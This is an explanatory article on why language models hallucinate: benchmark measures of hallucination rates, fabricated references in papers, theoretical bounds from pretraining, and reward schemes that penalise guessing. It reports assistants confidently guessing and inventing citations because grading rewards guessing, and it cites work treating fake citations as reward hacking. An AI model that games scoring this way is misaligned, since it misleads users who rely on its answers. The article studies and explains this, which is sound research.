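# Why Language Models Hallucinate, and Whether Labelling the Source or Status of Inputs Reduces It

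## What counts as hallucination, and what is a provenance label?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each time calculating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They produce a lot of accurate text, but they also hallucinate, which is researchers' term for producing falsehoods such as the date of a meeting that never took place or a reference to an article that nobody wrote. These falsehoods appear in the same even tone as the accurate text.

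A provenance label is a mark on a piece of text that shows where a statement came from or whether anyone has checked it. People label the material they give a model in the hope that it will base its answers on the reliable parts. Whether this works depends on why models hallucinate and on what counts as a hallucination. Researchers don't fully agree on the definition, even though the word is widely used.

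### How a model comes to answer a question

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides a model's development into six stages, from data collection to use, and looks for causes of hallucination in each. Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which the developer runs it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and has it predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that really came next slightly more probable. If the finished model can say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it is because predicting text about the novel shaped the weights, not because anyone entered that fact. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without having the text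 in its input.

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given, so it may well follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Those ratings can reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

When somebody then uses the model, the weights normally stay fixed. The answer depends on the weights and the context, which is all the text the model receives, including instructions, the question, the conversation so far, any documents and any stored notes. Notes matter more in longer tasks because a context window holds a limited amount of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, used to compress its earlier work into a summary whenever the window filled up. Each compression could lose details,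 such as why a fix had failed. Codex can now keep notes from one window to the next and search the older windows. A note is output when the model writes it and input when the model reads it back, so a mistake in it can cause further errors later.

### False, unsupported, or both

An answer draws on both the model's weights and its context, so researchers can check whether it is true of the world (factuality) or whether it matches the supplied text (faithfulness). An answer often passes one check and fails the other.

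Suppose a user supplies a short passage naming Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and asks who wrote the book. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the passage and is false. The answer "Jane Austen, who completed the manuscript in 1797" is unfaithful to the passage, which doesn't contain that date, but as Alansari and Luqman point out in discussing this example, such an addition may be true. The model may have drawn it from its parametric knowledge. The answer still fails a reader who wanted only what the passage contained.

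If the passage instead wrongly names Dickens and the model repeats the name, the answer is faithful to the passage but false. This is a carried-forward error, a false or doubtful statement in the input that the model repeats or acts on as if it were established. It is also a knowledge conflict, because the passage contradicts the information in the model's weights, and here the model followed the incorrect passage.

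Fabrication is a different failure, in which the model invents a specific detail, such as a date, quotation or reference, that no source contains. Hallucination, defined broadly enough to cover all these cases, is output stated as fact that is false or that neither the training data nor the context supports.

The difference between fabrication and carried-forward error matters for labels. Somebody could have marked a carried-forward error as doubtful because it was already in the input, but a fabricated reference did not exist until the model generated it, so there was nothing to mark.

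### One word, several measurements

The literature uses the word more loosely. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) trace it to work from 2017 on turning data tables into prose, and then to research on summarisation in 2020. Both tasks start from a source, so hallucination meant departing from that source. Once people began asking models questions without giving them a document, answers were compared with facts about the world instead, and some later definitions also included ignored instructions and faulty logic.

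*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and only 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating a model's uncertainty. In a small survey of 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only 4 reported having done so in their own work.

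Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. A researcher who measures faithfulness would count the remark about 1797 as a hallucination. One who measures factuality would look up the date and, if it is right, would not. Norman and colleagues define a hallucination as an unqualified statement that a human expert judges incoherent, incorrect or unverified. "Unverified" includes giving no source, so by their definition the remark is a hallucination even if it is true.

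Kim and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and divide these into two kinds by asking the question again in about ten different wordings, none of which adds a hint. If the model answers any of them correctly, the original error was a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, to which people answer "two" although they know it was Noah. If the model gives a confident wrong answer to every wording, the error is a "confabulation", and the model probably lacks the fact in its weights or can't retrieve it. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at some point, the case does not count as hallucination.

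The test's designers acknowledge that it is biased, because trying more wordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse. The confabulation count is therefore an upper bound. The distinction still reflects a real difference. When the team used it to re-examine 14 published methods, correction techniques worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Detection techniques flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident error, so in a good part of the detection literature, researchers have been measuring uncertainty that readers could already see.

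### Provenance labels and where they sit

There are two kinds of provenance label. A source label names who or what a statement came from, such as a newspaper, a database or "the user". A status label, such as "verified", "unverified" or "rumour", marks how well established the statement is. A statement's source does not determine its status, since a reputable newspaper may print a rumour and an anonymous forum post may be correct.

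A label can appear in the prompt, for instance as a line above each search result, so that the model has both the label and the statement in its context when it answers. A label can also be part of a stored note, as when an agent records that a server is out of memory and adds "user's guess, not checked". That label only helps if it is still attached when the agent rereads the note, perhaps after several rounds of summarising. A developer can also label each training document with its origin. Training on these labels affects the model's weights, and the user's prompt doesn't have to mention them.

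Wherever the label is placed, the aim is selective trust, which means relying less on bad inputs without also relying less on good ones. Suppose a model is given ten notes, five correct and five mistaken. If it ignores all ten, it avoids five errors but also loses the correct information in the other five, and a test that counted only errors would score this as a success. When a model fabricates something, there is no input to label. Labels might still affect fabrication indirectly, by making the model generally more cautious or by giving it a real source to name, but that needs separate evidence.

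### How researchers count hallucinations

On a test of 100 factual questions, a model answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 20, which researchers call abstention. Its accuracy is 60%, but its hallucination rate depends on which questions are counted. The 20 wrong answers are 20% of all the questions and 25% of the 80 the model attempted. They are also 50% of the 40 it did not answer correctly, which measures how often it guessed when it did not have the right answer. All three rates are legitimate, and a developer could publish any of them.

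The 50% figure follows the method of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, so they can rely only on their parametric knowledge. Another language model grades the answers, according to Artificial Analysis's method notes. The test also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts abstentions as zero; the model in the example would score 40.

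Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort (the setting at which a model does the most computation before answering). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

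It is easy to misread 59% as "wrong more than half the time". It means nothing of the kind, because the rate leaves out every question the model got right. For some models the published accuracy, rate and net score are enough to work out the whole split, to within a point or so:

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
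| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate is about fourteen times Argon's. It answers roughly one question in eight wrongly. Argon does so about once in fifty, but leaves half the questions without a full answer. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by comparison, has a rate of 8%.

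The rate and the accuracy can also move independently. In the original version of the test, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found Grok 4 and GPT-5 level at 39% accuracy, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. (The firm replaced many of the questions in October 2026, so old and new scores are not directly comparable.)

AA-Omniscience supplies no documents, so it cannot measure whether a model is faithful to one. Other tests do use documents. The Vectara leaderboard, which Norman and colleagues describe, scores summaries, and a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination when checked against the case files. Neither kind of test detects carried-forward errors, because the model either has no faulty document to repeat or passes by copying the document's mistakes. To detect these errors, an experimenter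 has to plant a statement known to be false and check what the model does with it.

### Invented references

Fabrication is easiest to count in references, since a cited article either exists or does not. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models for the full reference. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The team looked for each title in four bibliographic indexes and counted the reference as fabricated if none listed such a paper.

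The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The rate was 55.4% across all 24,518 responses and 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

The choice of denominator also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest headline fabrication rate, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, almost never declined and fabricated 13.0% of its references.

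The headline rates also leave out some fabricated details. When a model cited a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time but the correct author list only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and made up the co-authors.

Topaz and colleagues could check whether the models were repeating bad references from their training data, because 50 of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference. The models almost never reproduced that reference and made up a new one instead, which points to fabrication rather than an error copied from the training text.

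None of these percentages transfers directly to everyday use. Web search may well lower them, and the prompts demanded a complete reference, which encourages models to invent one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, supports the second point because it found no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request any. It concludes that asking for citations induces the fabrication. That seems fair for references, but the uncited responses may still have contained invented dates or figures.

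Many people do ask language models for references, though, and invented ones have appeared in papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references always fail to match because of garbled formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, a repository for social science and law. They projected a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

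The method cannot identify which individual references are invented, and the case for attributing the rise to language models rests partly on timing. But the excess was also larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing. It was spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few, which is what one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one.

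When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references had survived review. Anyone who gives a model one of the articles containing them is supplying a false reference from a respectable journal, and nothing distinguishes it from the other references. If the model repeats the reference, it is carrying forward an error that another model fabricated.

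## Why does pretraining produce false statements?

Language models sometimes produce false statements because they learned from false text. Some of the invented references now in journals, for example, will probably end up in the training data of later models. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even if every document it learns from is true. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

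The result does not hold for every model. A model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting true training documents at random. But such a model would be very bad at pretraining's task, which is to give each text a probability close to how often it occurs. A model that matched those frequencies perfectly would also make no errors, but it would need an unrealistic amount of data. The proof is about ordinary base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained), which learn the frequencies fairly well from limited text.

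### Turning a writer into a classifier

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them, which looks easier. Kalai and colleagues call the recognition task Is-It-Valid. They divide a set of plausible statements, such as every sentence that gives some person a birthday, into valid statements, V, and errors, E. A classifier then has to tell the two apart in a test where half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E.

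A base model can take this test without extra training because it already gives every statement a probability. The proof counts a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "error" if it isn't. (A model that put all its probability on errors, evenly spread, would give each of them exactly 1/|E|.) Nobody needs to build this classifier. It is a way to measure how well the model's probabilities separate truth from falsehood, and the theorem connects that measurement to what the model writes:

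err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the proportion of the model's output that is false.
- err_iiv is the proportion of Is-It-Valid items that the model misclassifies.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. For one person's birthday in a fixed format it is 1/364, since one date is right and 364 are wrong (ignoring leap years).
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that has a probability above 1/|E| and the share of real text that does.

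Suppose, for illustration, that a model misclassifies 20% of the birthday items and has a δ of 0.02. Then err is at least 0.40 − 0.003 − 0.02, so at least about 38% of its birthday statements are false. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, the ratio becomes 2/364 and the bound falls only slightly, to about 37%.

The factor of two arises because errors make up half of the test. One kind of misclassification is an error that the model rates above the cut-off. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate of the model's output as to the misclassification rate on the test.

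The remaining misclassifications are valid statements that the model rates too low. Suppose these make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model must also put 30% of its own output below the cut-off, give or take δ. True statements can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

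In the extreme case, a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

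### Why the calibration term is small

The bound is useful only if δ is small, which requires the model to be well calibrated. Calibration means roughly what it does for a weather forecaster, whose "30% chance of rain" days should turn out rainy about 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect it after pretraining. If a model put too little probability on the statements above the cut-off, its predictions would improve if all of those probabilities were multiplied by a number slightly larger than one and the rest were rescaled to fit. Pretraining keeps making such improvements until none this easy remain.

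OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4, which the paper reprints, are some evidence that real models behave this way. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. But a model with a small δ can still be bad. One that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero and be nearly always wrong.

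### Facts that appear once

Given the theorem, the remaining question is which statements a model can't classify. A model can recognise a correctly spelled sentence it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model judge a statement about someone else's.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

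The proof holds even if the model memorises every birthday that appears only once in its training data. These once-seen birthdays matter because they give an estimate of how many birthdays are missing altogether. Alan Turing devised the method, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. Similarly, a high share of birthdays mentioned only once suggests that many more people have birthdays the corpus never mentions. A calibrated base model still states birthdays for these people about as often as real text would, and almost all of those dates are wrong.

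*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already connected Good–Turing estimation to language models, but it covered only freely generated text, with no questions and no option to abstain. The 2025 proof adds both. Including abstention lets the proof address the suggestion of putting many "I don't know" answers in the training text. A calibrated model would learn to abstain as often as the text does and would still guess the rest of the time.

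The full version of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a billion examples, the middle terms take off about one percentage point and leave 0.19 − δ. With a million examples they take off about twelve points. So the "about 20%" in the summary is fair for very large training sets and much too strong for small ones. The team also describes a calibrated model that errs at almost exactly the singleton rate, by memorising everything it sees and guessing evenly about the rest, so no much stronger bound of this kind is possible.

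The bound gives no reason to expect errors on facts that training text repeats often. Country capitals, for example, have a singleton rate close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Errors are more likely on details that appear only once, such as those in obituaries or the minutes of town meetings. According to the 2023 paper, there is also no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, which follow from a rule.

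Topaz and colleagues found that models fabricated more than half of their references, although this reasoning suggests that models should be fairly reliable on them. A published article usually appears many times, on its author's web page, in a CV, on a preprint server and in other articles' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in the *Nature* version, but note that a higher error rate doesn't contradict a lower bound. They suggest that the cause is "poor models", by which they mean that the model represents this kind of information badly.

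The "poor model" explanation has independent support for some errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It processes the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. The explanation has less support for errors in references, where it rests on the reasonable remark that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Without a way to measure how badly a model represents references, "poor model" can be used to explain almost any error that the singleton rate doesn't predict.

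### Does every model have to hallucinate?

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that never hallucinates, which uses a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that models can abstain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* limits its claim to calibrated models, though its title can be read as covering every chatbot.

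The bound allows a system that makes no errors on unlearnable facts, but such a system must have a large δ, meaning that its output no longer follows the frequencies of the training text. Post-training can change a model in this way, and Kalai and colleagues write that well-aligned models *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense. The sense is narrow, since a model can depart from the text's frequencies and still be right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. Separately from the theorem, they argue that finished assistants still guess largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

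Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration alone isn't enough to prevent hallucination within Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They define a model as innovating if it gives any probability to a statement outside its training data. Suppose the world contains at most K facts, and the model has no information about which unseen statements are among them. If there are |U| unseen statements, each has a chance of at most K/|U| of being true. With a thousand facts and a million unseen statements, that is one in a thousand. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements therefore puts nearly all of it on false ones, and a model that puts it on just one has almost certainly picked a false one. Even with more data, a model can reliably avoid hallucinating only if it doesn't innovate.

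This conclusion is much stronger than the 2025 one, and it depends on a strong assumption. In this framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the training text could have produced, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. Real unseen statements are not all equally likely to be true. For example, a model that has learned addition can correctly state a sum that appears nowhere in its training text, and it has good grounds for preferring the right total to a wrong one. Das and Srivastava suggest that hallucination results from innovation without feedback about meaning, and that such feedback might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

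They did test a case that breaks the assumption. They trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked people and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be plausible reviews closely tracked the share that was new. But that question mostly tests whether the text makes sense, and models this simple write a lot of nonsense, so the experiment doesn't show much about factual claims by a modern model.

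Other impossibility arguments rely on the limits of computation. For instance, no program can quickly decrypt a properly encrypted message, so a model that always answers such questions will sometimes be wrong. Kalai and colleagues include decryption in their analysis, but again count "I don't know" as a valid answer. They also cite proofs of a trade-off for models that generalise beyond their training data. Across broad classes of languages, such a model either produces some invalid output or, like a model that often abstains, fails to produce the full range of valid output.

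### Objections

The blogger russabbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that the company's account confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. On this view, pretraining teaches a base model to produce fluent language, so there is no reason to expect its statements to be valid.

The blogger's description of pretraining is right, but it isn't much of an objection to the theorem. The proof assumes that a base model fits the distribution of its training text, not that it aims at truth, and derives how many false statements must follow when that text is entirely true. This adds a rate to the blogger's point, and a prediction about which facts the model will get wrong. Kalai and colleagues also reject a related explanation, that models err because they commit to one word at a time, since their bound applies to anything that fits a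 probability distribution to text, however it produces the words.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) disputes the broader view that hallucination is primarily a matter of confidence and calibration. It agrees that a model that detects its own uncertainty can avoid some false assertions, but notes that a model with perfect retrieval can still misread what it retrieves or fail to resolve a conflict between two facts. The 2025 theorem covers the resulting false statements, since it counts errors of every kind, but it makes no specific predictions about them.

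The objection with the most practical weight is about evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that the analysis names two contributors, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and the reward it gets for not abstaining, without separating them empirically. A wrong birthday from a finished assistant could come from either or both. (That study presents itself as an experimental complement to the theory, not a correction.)

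### Testing the rare-fact prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the once-seen-facts bound by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records giving an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The false share ended well below 100%, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

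Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on synthetic biographies with invented names, birth dates, colleges and employers. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data, so the predicted direction holds in neural networks too. The exact size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the strength of the relationship varied a lot between kinds of model and data, and Miao and Kearns chose not to treat the bound as an equation.

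In one experiment, the researchers deliberately worsened calibration by repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times each late in training. Hallucination dropped by about 40% in the smallest T5 model. Repeating some people's biographies can't teach a model anything about the others. The researchers think the repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated people, so it kept to facts it had learned when generating text freely. This fits the theory, in which the lower bound on hallucination falls as miscalibration grows.

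Repetition has drawbacks as a remedy. Accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, stayed roughly level, whereas it would have kept improving under ordinary training. A user who asks about one particular person gains little from a model that tends to write about someone else. Early repetition cut the GPT-2 models' hallucination by 8–10%, but late repetition made the models worse. Still, the result casts some doubt on routinely removing duplicates from training text, because facts that were repeated then appear only once.

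The experiment used small models and artificial biographies, and nobody has repeated it in the pretraining of a large commercial model. Kalai and Vempala also reviewed the paper for the journal that published it, so it isn't an especially adversarial test. Still, the experiment varied the cause directly and the effect changed, which observational studies of finished chatbots can't show.

### Errors in the training text

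Real training text contains mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise error rates. They don't treat this formally because the effect is straightforward: a model that matches the frequencies of a text full of conspiracy theories will produce conspiracy theories. The paper cites several studies in which models repeated falsehoods from their training data, and notes that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

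Correcting or removing the false documents would help with errors of this kind. It would do nothing for a birthday that no document contains.

### Knowing the facts and still answering wrongly

Both explanations so far involve a model that lacks the right information or has learned the wrong information. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for errors where neither is true. They propose that a strong association from pretraining can override the question. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Text often associates short distances with walking.

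The main test used pairs of scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. For each pair, a model wrote a description that fitted both scientists, plus one fact that ruled one of them out. The tested models then had to pick the right name without searching the web. Over 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight model settings produced no errors.

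The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately, once for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes account for 61% of all its errors. Across the eight settings, models answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where they chose the wrong scientist, and both wrongly in at most 5.5%, so missing knowledge can't explain all the errors. It still matters, because in every setting models chose the wrong scientist more often when they got at least one of the two facts wrong, though the gap was modest for DeepSeek without reasoning (41% against 34%). More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but didn't help Gemini.

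A second set of 500 everyday questions removed the need for stored facts almost entirely. In one, a tester is waiting at the pad to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. A model chose walking. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. (Gemini helped to write the scientist questions, so its low rate there may flatter it, and newer models have since replaced all of these.)

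So models do sometimes give a wrong answer when they have what they need for the right one. It is much less certain that frequency in the training text is the reason. Hu and colleagues offer a theorem in which the more frequent association wins, but its simplest form assumes that the details of the prompt don't shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is a large part of what the theorem is meant to explain. A looser version lets the prompt have a limited effect. The team couldn't inspect the models' training data to count the associations, so they used fame as a rough substitute, based on page views, page length and links. Every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. They conclude that specific associations, such as those between a person and a prize or university, draw models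 to the wrong answer, which may be right, but their data can't confirm it.

The models chose between two given names and did not have to invent one, so their errors are not fabrication in the strict sense either. The researchers leave open-ended invention outside the scope of their test. The 2025 theorem covers these errors, since it allows for poor models and for questions unlike the training text. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar trick question, whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead. However, the singleton rate does not predict such errors, because a model can answer wrongly even when the fact it needs appears many times in the training text and it can state that fact correctly when asked.

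## Why do trained assistants guess instead of saying they do not know?

Post-training could remove many of the errors that pretraining leaves, because developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. So far this has only partly worked. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tests that developers tune their models for.

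### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, the expected score of a guess is its chance of being right. A random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing, so a model gets the best expected score by always guessing, however unsure it is. Even with web search, guessing has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

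Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

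Accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates. Kalai and colleagues report that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, is gpt-5-thinking-mini, which answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would put the older model first, even though it attempted about 51 more questions in every hundred and got only two more right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the test's questions or reference answers are faulty, which could account for the two-point difference in accuracy but not the 49-point difference in errors.

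### A stated confidence threshold

The proposed repair is to tell the model how sure it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t). A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

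With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. The 2025 preprint lists it as 2, but that is an error, since its own formula gives 3. If a model is 50% confident in an answer, guessing scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so it does better to abstain and score 0. If it is 90% confident, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0 gives no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

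Even a mild penalty for wrong answers changes the SimpleQA ranking. At t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51.

Some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have used negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues build on this practice by proposing that each question's instructions state the penalty. They also want the penalty used in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, such as SWE-bench, which tests software fixes. They think a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

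Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. If nobody states it, a model tuned for a penalty of 1 will guess too often on a test with a penalty of 9. If the instructions give a confidence threshold, a single model can do best at every setting by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. Testers could check whether a model does this by asking it the same questions at several thresholds. The model still needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right, which a scoring rule can't supply by itself.

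### What happens when the reward changes

Benchmark scores affect a model only through the choices the model's developers make. Reinforcement learning tests the incentive argument more directly, because training uses the score to change the model's weights. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

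Suppose a group of responses contains a wrong answer and an "I don't know". If only correct answers earn a reward, these two responses score the same and training favours neither. If another response in the group is correct, training pushes the model away from abstaining. Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions gives "I don't know" a higher reward than the wrong answer, so a group with no correct answer now pushes the model towards abstaining.

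*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same two models with each kind of reward and tested them on four sets of factual questions. Without supporting documents, Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 32.1% correctly and 53.1% wrongly. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised both figures, to 36.7% and 63.3%. Training that gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error cut the error rate to 20.5% and left accuracy at 31.0%. Qwen2.5 7B followed the same pattern. Its error rate rose from 61.4% to 70.6% under the first reward and fell to 12.9% under the second, which also lowered its accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%.

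This is good evidence for the incentive explanation, because the two versions of each model differed only in the reward. The gap between them was widest on hard questions that almost no method could answer. On those questions, with documents supplied, the Llama model trained with right-or-wrong rewards hallucinated almost every time, while the version trained with the error penalty hallucinated on 15.5% and abstained on the rest.

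*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, with versions of the same two models.

| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Error penalty | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
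| Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Error penalty | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

Right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention in both models, but they didn't always increase errors. Llama had rarely abstained before training and learned to answer many more questions correctly, so its error rate fell. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and more of those abstentions turned into wrong answers than into right ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore raises the hallucination rate only when abstentions fall by more than correct answers rise.

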